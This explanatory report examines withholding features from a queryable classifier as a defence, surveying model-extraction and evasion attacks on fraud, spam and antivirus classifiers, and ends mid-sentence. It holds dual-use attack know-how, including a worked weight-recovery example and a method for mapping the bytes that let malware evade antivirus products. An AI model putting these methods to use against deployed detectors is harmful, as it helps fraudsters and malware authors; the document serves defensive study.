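# Withholding features from a deployed classifier to limit what attackers learn by querying it

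## What does it mean to withhold features from a classifier, and from whom?

Withholding features is a proposed defence for machine-learning classifiers that outsiders can query. The operator trains the deployed classifier on only some of the useful features and keeps the rest out of reach of queries, usually by putting them in a second model that is used to detect attacks and whose outputs stay hidden. The reasoning is that an attacker who can keep submitting inputs will eventually learn whatever the classifier's answers depend on, so some of the useful features should not affect those answers. The proposal belongs to adversarial machine learning, a field that developed around spam filters and malware detectors, where the people a classifier is meant to stop can also query it.

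A classifier is a function that assigns a label, such as "malicious" or "benign", to an input. The input is usually written as a vector x = (x₁, …, xₙ), as in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018). Each entry is a feature, a measured attribute of the thing being examined.

A hypothetical online marketplace wants to stop orders from fraudulent accounts. It can compute six features for each order, and in its records all six help distinguish fraudulent orders from honest ones.

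| Feature | Typical honest order | Typical fraudulent order | Deployed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 2 years | 3 days | uses it |
| Payment cards added this week | 0 | 5 | uses it |
| Order value | $60 | $900 | uses it |
| Delivery address matches billing address | yes | no | withheld |
| Other accounts seen on the same device | 0 | 12 | withheld |
| Seconds spent at checkout | 90 | 8 | withheld |

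The classifier that accepts or rejects orders uses account age, cards and order value. The marketplace still records the other features for every order, but they never affect whether an order goes through.

Anyone who can open an account can place an order and see what happens to it. This is black-box access, the ability to submit inputs and see the answers without seeing the model or its training data. An order placed to learn from the answer is a query, or probe. The marketplace returns only a yes or a no, but some services return a probability for each label, so an attacker can learn more from each query.

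Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that even an attacker with only black-box access knows what task the classifier performs and must have some idea of the kind of features it uses, because otherwise they couldn't choose what to change. A fraudster who has never seen the marketplace's code can guess that addresses and devices might matter, but the marketplace keeps the classifier's answers from confirming that guess.

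It withholds this from everyone who places orders because it cannot tell in advance who is honest. This does not protect against an insider, or against a thief who obtains the training data with all six columns. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) cautioned that an operator cannot assume everything in a training set is secret unless attackers know nothing about the problem beforehand.

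### What an attacker may want from the answers

An attacker may want to get a bad input accepted, copy the classifier, or find out which features affect its output. A defence that works against one of these goals may do nothing against another.

Evasion means getting a malicious input classified as legitimate. Barreno and colleagues placed such attacks on a scale from targeted to indiscriminate. At the targeted end, the attacker wants to get one particular input through. For example, a fraudster with a buyer waiting for one $900 phone wants to change that order as little as possible. At the indiscriminate end, the attacker will use any fraudulent order that passes and brings in something to resell. Biggio and Roli warn that some authors instead call an attack targeted when it aims at one specific wrong label and indiscriminate when any wrong label will do, a distinction that disappears when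 there are only two labels.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, turned the targeted version into a mathematical problem. The attacker has an ideal input xᵃ, the order exactly as the fraudster would like to place it, and pays for every departure from it. An altered input x costs

a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

where aᵢ is the price of changing feature i by one unit. The task is to find the cheapest x that the classifier accepts, with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. For the fraudster, removing surplus cards costs little, ageing the account by a month costs a month, and cutting the order value rather defeats the purpose.

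Lowd and Meek note that an attacker with no preference among inputs needs no queries, because their set-up supplies one accepted input at the start. A real indiscriminate attacker has a harder task, since the most readily available accepted order is usually an honest one, which earns nothing. Still, the extreme case shows that the difficulty depends heavily on what the attacker will settle for, so a result about targeted evasion may not carry over to indiscriminate evasion.

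Copying the classifier, or model extraction, is a different undertaking. The attacker collects queries and answers and trains a model on them, the surrogate. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate two motives for doing so. A thief wants a working model without the expense of developing one. An attacker on reconnaissance wants a private stand-in on which to prepare later attacks, evasion among them. The thief cares about accuracy, meaning how often the surrogate is right. For reconnaissance the more useful measure is fidelity, meaning how often the surrogate agrees with the original, mistakes included:

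fidelity = Pr [ surrogate(x) = original(x) ], for x drawn from a distribution D

If the marketplace's classifier is right about 90% of orders, a surrogate that is right about every order has a fidelity of only 90%. Fidelity also depends on the choice of D, because a surrogate can match the original on ordinary orders but differ on the unusual ones a fraudster would construct. Perfect fidelity is not always a sensible benchmark. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and training settings, and the best copy still reached only 93.4% fidelity because training involves chance.

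An attacker can test whether a feature matters by submitting two orders that differ only in that feature. If one passes and the other fails, the feature matters, and the pair also shows in which direction. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness. They studied linear classifiers, which add up a weight for each feature and reject totals above a threshold. They proved that when all the features are yes-or-no, deciding whether a given feature has a sign witness is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. The difficulty comes from features with very small weights. Such a feature changes the result only when the others add up to almost exactly the threshold, and finding a combination that does so can be as hard as picking, from a long list of whole numbers, some that sum to a given total.

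That protects the defender less than one might hope, because a spammer can evade a filter fairly easily without working out everything the filter uses. Lowd and Meek also gave an algorithm that, with polynomially many queries, finds an accepted input needing at most twice the minimum number of changes. They tried it on spam filters with almost 290,000 features. More than half the time, the disguised message needed at most 17% more changes than the minimum. The median attack took between 9,000 and 261,000 queries, depending on the filter and on the list of words the attacker could use.

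A withheld feature has no sign witness, so two orders that differ only in the number of accounts on the device always get the same answer from the marketplace. Lowd and Meek call such a feature irrelevant to the adversary, and it is irrelevant to getting past the deployed classifier. The defence depends on the feature becoming relevant later, when the operator uses it to look for signs of an attack in the accepted orders.

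### Withheld, secret and pruned features

Write an input as (p, w), where w is the value of one feature and p stands for all the others. The deployed classifier f does not depend on that feature if

f(p, w) = f(p, w′) for every p, w and w′.

This holds for any withheld feature but not for a secret feature, which the deployed classifier uses but whose identity or value the operator does not disclose. Suciu and colleagues observe that security companies often rely more on secret features than on a secret learning algorithm to protect their systems. A commercial malware detector may combine known features, such as the system calls a program makes, with undisclosed ones, such as a reputation score for the file. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues thought that concealing the feature set might be realistic for systems with few deployments.

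If the marketplace had put the device count into its deployed classifier without disclosing it, the device count would be a secret feature, but a patient fraudster could still stumble on it. The fraudster might place the same order from a phone with twelve accounts behind it and then from a new phone, and get two different answers. The fraudster could then buy another phone without knowing what the marketplace measures. Suciu and colleagues allow for this by distinguishing the features an attacker can read from the features an attacker can change. Keeping a feature secret removes it from the first group, but an attacker may still be able to change it indirectly.

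A withheld feature, on the other hand, need not be secret. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, are explicit about this. In their design the attacker submits complete inputs and knows that all the features exist, but cannot tell from the answers that some of them are informative. They say that they do not advocate "feature hiding" and rely instead on misrepresenting how important the features are, which they take to be compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule that security should not rest on the attacker's ignorance of the system. At the marketplace, the delivery address is on the order form for everyone to see. The answers just never reveal that a mismatch with the billing address is a sign of fraud. (A fraudster may of course suspect it anyway.)

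Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) use misleading wording in a companion paper, *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. They call their proposal "feature hiding", the phrase rejected here, and write at one point that the classification model includes all features. In their experiment, however, they withheld features in the sense of the equation, deleting half the features from the training data and cutting every incoming query down to the remaining half before passing it to the model.

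Pruned features are harder to tell from withheld ones, since the equation holds for both. Engineers drop features for many reasons unrelated to queries, such as when a feature adds little accuracy or takes too long to compute. Some training methods also prune features automatically. For example, a linear model with an L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each weight, tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Features can also be dropped for security. Sethi and colleagues describe work by Zhang and others in 2015 that chose a reduced feature set by optimising both accuracy and resistance to evasion. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, discuss a study of intrusion detection in which spurious artefacts in the training data could lead a detector to rely on the wrong features. Leaving such features out ought to make a detector more robust.

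Pruning removes the features an operator can best do without, whereas withholding removes features the operator would otherwise want in the model and keeps them for another use. If the marketplace dropped checkout time because it hardly helped, and stopped recording it, a fraudster would notice no difference, but the marketplace would have nothing in reserve. This report is about withholding and discusses secret and pruned features for comparison.

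### How the idea developed

In an early paper on the problem, *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out that in fields such as spam and fraud detection, an adversary manipulates the data to produce false negatives, malicious inputs that pass as legitimate. They worked out the attacker's best strategy, assuming the attacker knew the classifier perfectly. A year later, Lowd and Meek called that assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by querying the classifier. If the attacker has to learn from queries, the defender has some control over how much the attacker learns.

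In 2006 Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks that corrupt the training data from "exploratory" attacks, which try to discover information about the classifier without altering its training, for instance by probing it. The only defence they listed against indiscriminate exploratory attacks was information hiding. They also imagined a learner that tricks an attacker into believing that a particular intrusion was missing from the training data. The apparent gap would act as a honeypot, or decoy, and a rise in that kind of intrusion would reveal the attackers. This is similar in spirit to withholding a feature, though they labelled their whole discussion of defences speculative. In 2010 Barreno and colleagues added the options of limiting or falsifying the feedback an attacker receives, while conceding that no operator can close every channel.

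Unlike the approaches above, the two 2018 papers, both from a group around Sethi and Kantardzic at the University of Louisville, proposed leaving good features out of the model on purpose. They presented this as counter-intuitive because much of the field was moving towards models with as many informative features as possible. Sethi and colleagues argued that if important features were missing from the deployed classifier, "no amount of probing" would show an attacker that those features mattered. They acknowledged that this has no direct benefit in stopping evasion from starting. A fraudster who has to imitate honest customers in three respects may well get through sooner than one who has to imitate them in six. They claimed that the benefit comes later, when the defender has to notice the attack and retrain the classifier to recover from it.

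## How well can attackers copy or map a classifier through its answers?

Withholding features is worthwhile only if the classifier's answers would otherwise reveal a lot. An attacker who copies a classifier can predict its answers, and one who maps it knows which parts of an input those answers depend on. The difficulty of either depends first on what the service returns. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) lists five possibilities: the label alone, the label with its probability, the probabilities of the few likeliest labels, the probabilities of all the labels, and the raw scores behind those probabilities. It also notes that a label chosen from K possibilities carries at most log₂ K bits, so the marketplace's yes or no carries at most one bit per order. A probability with several decimal places can carry far more, and the attacks that need the fewest queries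 rely on it.

### Solving for the weights

Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, multiplies each of d features by a weight, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b))

Rearranged, this is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose the features x and has seen p, so each answer gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. There are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 suitable queries are enough to find them all.

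Suppose the marketplace told each customer the probability that their order was fraudulent, based on only two features: the number of payment cards added this week (x₁) and the order value in hundreds of dollars (x₂). A fraudster places three orders.

| Order | Cards added | Value | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | $200 | 4.74% | −3 |
| B | 2 | $200 | 26.89% | −1 |
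| C | 0 | $800 | 50.00% | 0 |

Orders A and B differ only in cards, so 2w₁ = 2 and w₁ = 1. Orders A and C differ only in value, so 6w₂ = 3 and w₂ = 0.5. Putting both weights back into order A gives b = −4. The fraudster now has the whole classifier. If the marketplace rejects anything above 50%, then among orders with no new cards, it rejects one for $900, which scores 62%, and accepts any under $800. Not every set of three orders would have worked, since three orders without new cards, for instance, would have left the weight on cards unknown.

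*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that real services were exposed to this kind of copying. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all sold predictions from machine-learning models at the time and returned probabilities or similar confidence values. The researchers trained logistic regressions on six two-class data sets and extracted each with exactly d + 1 queries, where d is the number of input dimensions. This took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy gave the same label as its original on every input tested. At Google's prices, an extraction would have cost less than ten cents, however much data the owner had used for training.

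With more than two labels, the equations are no longer linear, so the attacker has to solve them numerically, much as one would train a model. This took 260 queries on average and 650 for the largest model, again with perfect agreement. For small neural networks with 20 hidden units, about 5,400 queries on average gave over 99.9% agreement, and ten times as many gave agreement on every tested input.

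Tramèr and colleagues also ran the attack online, against models they had trained in their own Amazon accounts. Amazon's service sorted numerical features into ranges before the model used them, so the attackers first had to find the boundaries of those ranges. They used between 278 and 1,485 queries to make copies that matched the original models on all tested inputs, and the most expensive copy cost 15 cents. The service made this easier by accepting queries with missing features and treating those features as zero, which let the attackers isolate one weight at a time.

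Attackers can recover training examples as well as weights from some models. Kernel logistic regression computes its answers from stored training examples, so these are among the values an attacker tries to recover. Tramèr and colleagues recovered recognisable handwritten digits from such a model. A model trained without the withheld features could leak its training examples in the same way, but those examples would not include the withheld features.

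Rounding the probabilities to four or five decimal places made no difference to the equation-solving attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still did far better than an attack that saw only labels.

### Tracing the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree tests one feature of an input at a time until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a label and a confidence value. The confidence does not change smoothly with the input, so there are no weights to solve for. Tramèr and colleagues instead used the confidence to identify leaves, because two inputs that get the same label with exactly the same confidence have probably reached the same leaf.

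Their toy example is a tree that classifies items by colour and by size, from 0 to 100. The attacker starts with a red item of size 50 and notes the tag the tree returns. Red items of size 0 and size 100 each get a different tag from the first item, so the tree must split on size somewhere below 50 and somewhere above it. The attacker repeatedly halves the gaps to find the splits at 40 and 60, then changes the colour while keeping the size at 50 and learns that only red items reach this leaf. The full rule for the leaf is therefore red and larger than 40 but no larger than 60. The attacker can work out the rules for other leaves in the same way, starting from each new tag seen along the way.

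A quicker version of the attack exploits services that accept incomplete inputs. The attacker starts with every feature blank and fills in one at a time. Only the feature tested at the top of the tree changes the answer, and the attacker then repeats the process one level down. This also maps the tree, showing which features it tests and in what order. On eight public trees from BigML, the quicker version needed 1,150 to 29,609 queries, and its copies agreed with the originals on at least 99.7% of test data.

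The attack can't use identifiers to tell leaves apart when several leaves share one. A tree for detecting spam had 219 leaves but only 78 different identifiers, and the slower version of the attack missed some of the splits. Its copy agreed with the original on every randomly generated input, but on only 87.2% of the real emails in the test set.

### When only labels come back

An attacker who sees only labels, not probabilities, can still find the decision boundary, the line or surface where the label changes. Given one accepted and one rejected input, the attacker tries the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. Enough points on the boundary of a linear classifier determine its weights. Tramèr and colleagues tested a method of this sort devised by Lowd and Meek. It took about 2,050 queries on average, roughly fifty times as many as solving equations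 with probabilities.

The more general approach is to train a surrogate on the labels, and its success depends on which inputs the attacker submits. Tramèr and colleagues compared a baseline of random inputs with inputs found by searching for the classifier's decision boundary, and with a method they called adaptive retraining. In adaptive retraining, the attacker trains a rough surrogate on a first batch of answers, submits inputs that the surrogate is least sure about, and retrains, repeating this for several rounds.

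Adaptive retraining did best on linear classifiers. With 827 queries on average, it produced surrogates that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of tested inputs. For models with more than two labels, over 99.9% agreement took 26,000 queries on average, a hundred times as many as when the classifier returned probabilities. On small neural networks, the choice of inputs made little difference, and about 108,000 queries per model gave 99.2% agreement on test data. The researchers doubted that paying for more queries would be worthwhile compared with simply buying the predictions. They did not try to extract decision trees from labels alone.

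None of these attacks needs real data, and Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning: A Critical Review and Active Learning Study*, considered this their critical weakness, because a randomly generated input rarely resembles anything an honest user would submit. At the marketplace, such an input might describe a nine-year-old account that added 4,000 payment cards this week. Miller and colleagues argued that each such query is suspicious by itself, that a service could easily detect even tens of them, and that spreading them over many bots with ten queries each would not help the attacker. Query monitoring is based on this reasoning.

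They did not test this argument, because their experiments dealt with a different problem, but it seems sound against random queries. It is weaker against equation solving, which works with any d + 1 independent inputs, including ones that would not look odd, such as orders A, B and C above. It is also weaker against an attacker who has many real inputs to start from. Miller and colleagues also objected that Tramèr and colleagues had left out deep networks and very large feature spaces, where an attack might need orders of magnitude more queries. Later work on neural networks has largely supported this objection.

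### Recovering a neural network's weights

A surrogate only has to imitate the classifier's answers, but cryptographers have been trying to recover the weights themselves, up to changes that don't affect the answers. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, trace work on extraction back to 1991 and date the cryptographic approach to 2020, when Nicholas Carlini and others argued that model extraction is a form of cryptanalysis. In this view, the weights are like a secret key, and the attacker learns about them by choosing inputs and studying the outputs.

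The attacks exploit a common design called a ReLU network. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is not. As a result, the network's output is made up of straight pieces joined at creases, and each crease is a place where some neuron switches on or off. If the service returns the raw output f, the attacker can test for a crease at an input x by taking the same small step δ in both directions and computing

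f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x)

The result is zero on a straight piece. On a crease made by a first-layer neuron with weights a, it is c·|a·δ|, where δ is the step and c is an unknown constant. By taking steps in different directions, the attacker can therefore find the neuron's weights up to a common factor, and a further procedure determines the sign. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs and attack the second layer in the same way, then each later layer in turn.

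If the classifier returns only labels, the attacker cannot see f, but the decision boundary bends wherever it crosses a crease. Following the boundary and measuring its bends takes a great many queries. In 2025 Carlini and others published a label-only attack and reported that the work it requires is polynomial in the size of the network, meaning that it grows at a manageable rate. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) showed in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that this does not always hold. Deep networks can contain neurons that almost never switch off and so almost never produce a bend. A single such neuron can block the attack, and the number of queries needed to catch it switching grows exponentially with depth. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering these neurons indirectly, from bends that neurons in the next layer cause.

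In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo completed the first label-only extraction of trained deep ReLU networks with no inside access at any step (*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, 2026). Carlini and others had previously done this only on an artificial network with untrained weights. Ito, Miura and Todo attacked networks that classify small images of digits or clothing, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They recovered every neuron except those that were active at most 1% of the time, and their copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of test inputs.

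Those test inputs were random noise, however, so the figures do not measure how often the copies would agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as input. Copying each network with four hidden layers took about 5.3 billion queries, and copying each one with six took about 106 billion. Amazon's service took roughly a tenth of a second to answer each query in 2016. At that speed, copying a network with about 13,500 weights and constants would take 17 years if the 5.3 billion queries were sent one after another.

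Liu and colleagues removed one of the assumptions for convolutional networks, an image-processing design in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the picture. A neuron's recovered weights are zero for the inputs it doesn't use, and the researchers worked out the patch size and the layer's other settings from the pattern of zeros. They recovered the exact layout of every network they tested, both from raw outputs and from labels.

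Larger networks are still difficult to copy. Biswas and colleagues tried to reconstruct two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their copies agreed with the originals on only 56.4% and 58.3% of inputs, even though the attack had access to the networks' internals that no outside attacker would have. They add that even high agreement would not prove that an attack had found the right weights. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, or doubling everything that goes into a neuron and halving what comes out, does not change the network's answers, so any of these equivalent networks would serve a fraudster equally well.

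### Tables and antivirus products

*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on language models, driving systems and financial models, among others. It also reports that existing theory cannot determine how extractable a model is under given constraints, so most of what is known comes from experiments on particular kinds of model.

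The marketplace's data would form a table, with a row for each order and a column for each feature. Recent attacks on classifiers of such data don't need real examples, but they do use the classifier's output probabilities. *TabKD* (Pereira, Khadka and Lei, 2026) builds on the observation that these classifiers often depend on combinations of features. For example, a new account and an expensive order may each be harmless alone but suspicious together. The method divides each feature into eight ranges, with boundaries where the classifier's answers change. It then generates artificial inputs so that every pair of ranges from two different features appears about equally often. For F features there are 64 × F(F − 1)/2 pairs, or 5,824 for a census data set with 14 features. The method also favours inputs on which the surrogate still disagrees with the original classifier.

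Pereira and colleagues tested six methods on four data sets and four types of classifier. TabKD had the highest agreement in 14 of the 16 combinations, with results from 81.1% to 97.0%. TabExtractor (Jin and others, 2025), which generates inputs on which the classifier has low confidence, reached 69.1% to 90.5%. Those figures are only a rough guide to the original's performance, because its inventors had released no code and Pereira and colleagues had to rebuild TabExtractor from its published description. The comparison may also be uneven because the other methods were limited to 9,600 queries each, and the paper gives no total for TabKD.

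The 97.0% comes from copying a neural network that predicts whether credit-card customers will default. Most customers do not, so a surrogate that always answered "no default" would agree with the original much of the time. The five rival methods scored between 88.8% and 90.9%, so TabKD beat the best of them by 6.1 percentage points, a smaller lead than the 97.0% alone suggests.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that classifiers made up of many models would be harder to copy. TabKD's results seem to fit this only partly. The average agreement between surrogate and classifier was 95.0% for neural networks, and 87.3% and 88.6% for two methods that combine many decision trees. But it was also low, at 87.2%, for a transformer, which is a single neural network of a more elaborate design. Every surrogate was the same small network with 32 hidden units, so the lower agreement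 may be due to the surrogate as much as to the classifier it was copying.

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies 11 antivirus products in everyday use that answer only yes or no, among them Windows Defender, Kaspersky and ESET. Its system, AVHunter, first compares a product's verdicts on altered versions of known malware to locate the bytes on which the verdict depends. It then trains a separate surrogate for each product to predict, from a complete file, both the verdict and the position of the decisive bytes.

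The researchers found fewer than 20 decisive bytes in 93.26% of the malware samples, which were files of up to a megabyte. They checked this against ClamAV, an open-source product whose detection rules are public. Where they could find the bytes that a ClamAV rule refers to, AVHunter's results overlapped with them in 97.39% of samples. The finished surrogates located 85.07% of the decisive bytes in new files and matched the products' verdicts 97.43% of the time, compared with 94.67% for the best earlier method, which learned from the verdicts alone.

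Agreement should be compared with a baseline here too. The test files were half malware and half harmless, and the products classified 91.46% of them correctly on average. A flawless detector built without any queries would therefore have agreed with the products 91.46% of the time on average. The queries helped most clearly with the weakest product, FProtect, which classified only about 66.22% of the files correctly. Its surrogate agreed with it on 97.88% of them, so the surrogate had learned the product's mistakes.

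Yang and colleagues also tested the maps by altering malware in the regions that the surrogates identified. On average, 83.78% of the altered malware evaded the products, compared with 9.43% and 20.87% for two general evasion methods that didn't use the maps. Over seven months of updates, the surrogates' average agreement with the seven products that the researchers could follow fell only from 97.53% to 95.94%.

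AVHunter needs about 67 queries to map one malware file, but copying a product takes many more. At that rate, the roughly 100,000 malware files in the training set require at least 6.7 million queries, and the set also held about as many harmless files. The researchers ran the products on their own computers with no limit on queries, whereas the marketplace sees every order a fraudster places. The study also covers only static detection, in which a product inspects a file without running it, and it focuses on samples with few decisive bytes.

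The attacks differ so much in what they require that their agreement figures are hard to compare directly.

| Target | Answers needed | Real data needed | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression (Tramèr and colleagues) | probabilities | none | 41 on average | 100% |
| Decision trees, quicker version (Tramèr and colleagues) | labels with confidence values | none | 1,150 to 29,609 | 99.7% to 100% |
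| Classifiers of tabular data (Pereira and colleagues) | probabilities | none | not stated | 81.1% to 97.0% |
| Linear classifiers (Tramèr and colleagues) | labels | none | 827 on average | over 99% |
| Deep ReLU networks (Ito and colleagues) | labels | none | 5.3 to 106 billion | 98.5% to 100%, on noise |
| Antivirus products (Yang and colleagues) | labels | about 200,000 files | about 67 per malware file | 97.4% |

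Hiding the probabilities means that copying a simple classifier takes about twenty times as much effort, but that is still not much. It can make recovering the weights of a deep network impractical. An attacker who only wants to imitate the classifier and has plenty of real inputs can do well with labels alone.

### The Proofpoint email filter

In most of these experiments, the researchers attacked models they had trained themselves or software running on their own machines. CVE-2019-20634, a public vulnerability record, describes a weakness in a commercial service, Proofpoint Email Protection, which screens incoming mail for organisations. The service wrote its scores into the message headers, which hold technical details most people never look at. According to the record, an attacker could collect these scores, build a "copy-cat" classifier from them, and use what it revealed to write malicious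 emails that scored better.

The attacker had two advantages. The filter returned numerical scores, when a more careful design would have revealed only whether a message got through, and the queries were emails, which are normal input for an email filter. The record establishes that copying was possible, but it doesn't give the number of queries or how closely the copy matched the filter. Removing the scores from the headers takes away the richest source of information, but anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can still send test messages and see which ones arrive.

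## How does leaving a feature out limit what queries reveal?

Leaving a feature out of a classifier limits what an attacker can learn, however many queries they send, because no answer depends on that feature. Hiding the classifier's scores makes each query less informative, but an attacker can make up for that by sending more queries.

Write an input as x = (x_S, x_H), where x_S holds the features that the deployed classifier uses and x_H holds the withheld ones. At the marketplace, x_S is account age, new payment cards and order value, while x_H is the address match, the number of accounts on the device and the checkout time. The deployed classifier f has the form

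f(x) = g(x_S)

where g is the rule that the operator trained on the used features alone.

### Why more queries don't help

Suppose two marketplaces deploy the same rule g. At one, fraudsters tend to order from devices with a dozen accounts, while at the other, the number of accounts on a device is unrelated to fraud. A fraudster who places the same order at both gets the same answer from both. Because the fraudster chooses each new order based on earlier answers, all later orders and answers are also the same at both. Even after a million orders, the two records are identical, so the fraudster can't tell from them at which marketplace the number of accounts is related to fraud.

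Information theory gives a more general version. Let θ stand for how the withheld features relate to fraud, K for everything the attacker knows beforehand, and T for the full record of queries and answers. If the attacker makes up queries using only K, earlier answers and chance, then

I(θ; T | K) ≤ I(θ; g | K)

The left side is the mutual information between θ and T given K, which measures how much the record adds to what the attacker already knew about θ. The right side measures how much g itself would add. So an attacker learns no more about the withheld features by querying than they would from a stolen copy of g.

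An attacker may still learn something from a stolen copy. If g penalises new accounts, a fraudster who knows that people often open new accounts in batches on one phone might guess that the device count matters too. The inequality also does not limit K, the attacker's prior knowledge.

The argument fails if the attacker queries with natural data, such as complete records of real orders. Suppose a fraudster obtains and submits 1,000 real orders. Using only x_S, the classifier accepts most of the honest orders and rejects most of the fraudulent ones. The fraudster can then compare the accepted and rejected orders and see that the rejected ones tend to come from crowded devices. The device count didn't affect any of the classifier's decisions, but in real orders it correlates with features that did.

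The Louisville group tests its defences with the Anchor Points attack, described in *'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018). The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features but sees only whether the classifier accepts or rejects an input. The attacker starts with a few legitimate inputs, such as emails from their own inbox, adds random noise to them and keeps the altered versions that the classifier accepts as starting points for further changes. This selection keeps the features that the classifier uses within the accepted range. The withheld features don't affect the classifier's answers, so over many rounds they tend to drift from their natural values. An attacker who left the withheld features as they were in the original inputs would give less away.

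### Two features and three rules

Sethi and colleagues illustrate the idea with two yes-or-no features and two training examples, a legitimate input (1,1) and a malicious input (0,0). At the marketplace, the first feature might be whether the account is over a year old, and the second whether the device has only one account on it. Either feature alone separates the two examples, so the operator can choose among rules that all classify the training data perfectly.

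| Rule | Accepted inputs | Chance that a random accepted input is (1,1) | What trying all four inputs shows about legitimate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features must be 1 | (1,1) | 1 | both features are 1 |
| Either feature must be 1 | (1,0), (0,1), (1,1) | 1/3 | both features are 1 |
| The first feature must be 1 | (1,0), (1,1) | 1/2 | the first feature is 1 |

The "both" rule is the hardest to get past, but an attacker who does get past it has an exact copy of the legitimate input.

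Under the "either" rule, an attacker who picks an accepted input at random has a two-in-three chance of getting one that contains a 0. In that case, the operator can recover by switching to a rule that checks the feature the attacker left at 0. But an attacker who tries all four inputs will see that changing either feature from 0 to 1 turns a rejection into an acceptance. The attacker can then infer that 1 is the legitimate value of both features and submit (1,1). Sethi and Kantardzic use this to argue that a rule built on both features reveals too much, whether it is strict or lenient.

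An attacker who tries every input against the "first only" rule learns that the first feature should be 1 but nothing about the second. If the attacker sends (1,0), an operator who secretly checks the second feature will notice.

The table also shows that withholding a feature helps only against an attacker who probes thoroughly, whose chance of producing (1,1) falls from certainty to one half. A careless attacker produces (1,1) more often when a feature is withheld, half the time under "first only" compared with a third under "either".

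Even that one half depends on the attacker setting the second feature by coin toss, which real attackers have little reason to do. In a targeted attack of the kind Lowd and Meek studied, an attacker starting from (0,0) would change the first feature and leave the second alone, since changing it gains nothing. The operator would then catch every attack. But an attacker who starts from a legitimate input already has the right value for the second feature and may never change it.

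### Data nullification

An attack like (1,1), which imitates legitimate data completely, is called data nullification, a term that Sethi and Kantardzic take from Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*. Such an attack does more damage than ordinary evasion because it leaves the operator with no way to recover using the existing features. If fraudulent orders follow the same distribution as honest ones on every feature that the marketplace records, then for any set A of orders that it might choose to accept,

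Pr[x in A | fraudulent] = Pr[x in A | honest]

A rule that rejects 90% of the fraudulent orders therefore also rejects 90% of the honest ones. More labelled examples or a better learning algorithm won't change this, so the marketplace has to find new features and collect new data, which is slow and expensive. It may not notice the attack until the owners of stolen cards complain, since the incoming orders look normal.

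If the fraudsters have imitated honest customers only in x_S, the equation holds for any rule based on x_S but can fail for rules that also use x_H. The marketplace can still find the fraudulent orders among those it accepted and train a new classifier to reject them. This is why Sethi and Kantardzic would rather make evasion slightly easier than risk data nullification.

The risk is greater if an attacker can imitate legitimate data completely and still do harm. A fraudster who uses a two-year-old account, one card, a matching address, an otherwise unused phone and a $60 order gains little. Malware authors may be less constrained, since a harmful program can request the same permissions as a harmless one. The two-feature example treats any accepted input as a successful attack, and so does the Anchor Points attack, which mixes accepted inputs to produce its final ones without checking that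 they would still do harm. Both probably make data nullification look easier than it is.

### From two features to ten

Sethi and colleagues extend the example to N yes-or-no features, all equal to 1 in the legitimate input and 0 in the malicious one. They suppose that an attacker sets every feature at random, and they compare classifier designs by the chance that such a probe passes and the chance that a passing probe is identical to the legitimate input. The table gives both chances for N = 10, which allows 1,024 possible inputs. This report adds the last row and the last column to their comparison. The column gives the chance of matching the legitimate input if the attacker probes without limit and then guesses whatever is still unknown.

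| Design | Accepts an input if | Random probe passes | Passing probe matches | Match after unlimited probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single feature | one particular feature is 1 | 50% | 1 in 512 | 1 in 512 |
| Tight boundary around legitimate data | all ten features are 1 | 0.1% | certain | certain |
| Tight boundary around malicious data | at least one feature is 1 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,023 | certain |
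| Majority vote | at least six features are 1 | 37.7% | 1 in 386 | certain |
| Random half | all features are 1 in a half chosen afresh for each query | 3.1% | 1 in 32 | certain |
| Five features withheld | all five used features are 1 | 3.1% | 1 in 32 | 1 in 32 |

The figures for majority vote correct a slip in the original. Sethi and colleagues put the share of probes that pass at one half when N is even, but this overlooks ties. Of the 1,024 inputs, 252 have exactly five 1s, which is not a majority. The other 772 divide equally between acceptance and rejection, so 386 pass. In general, for even N, the share is

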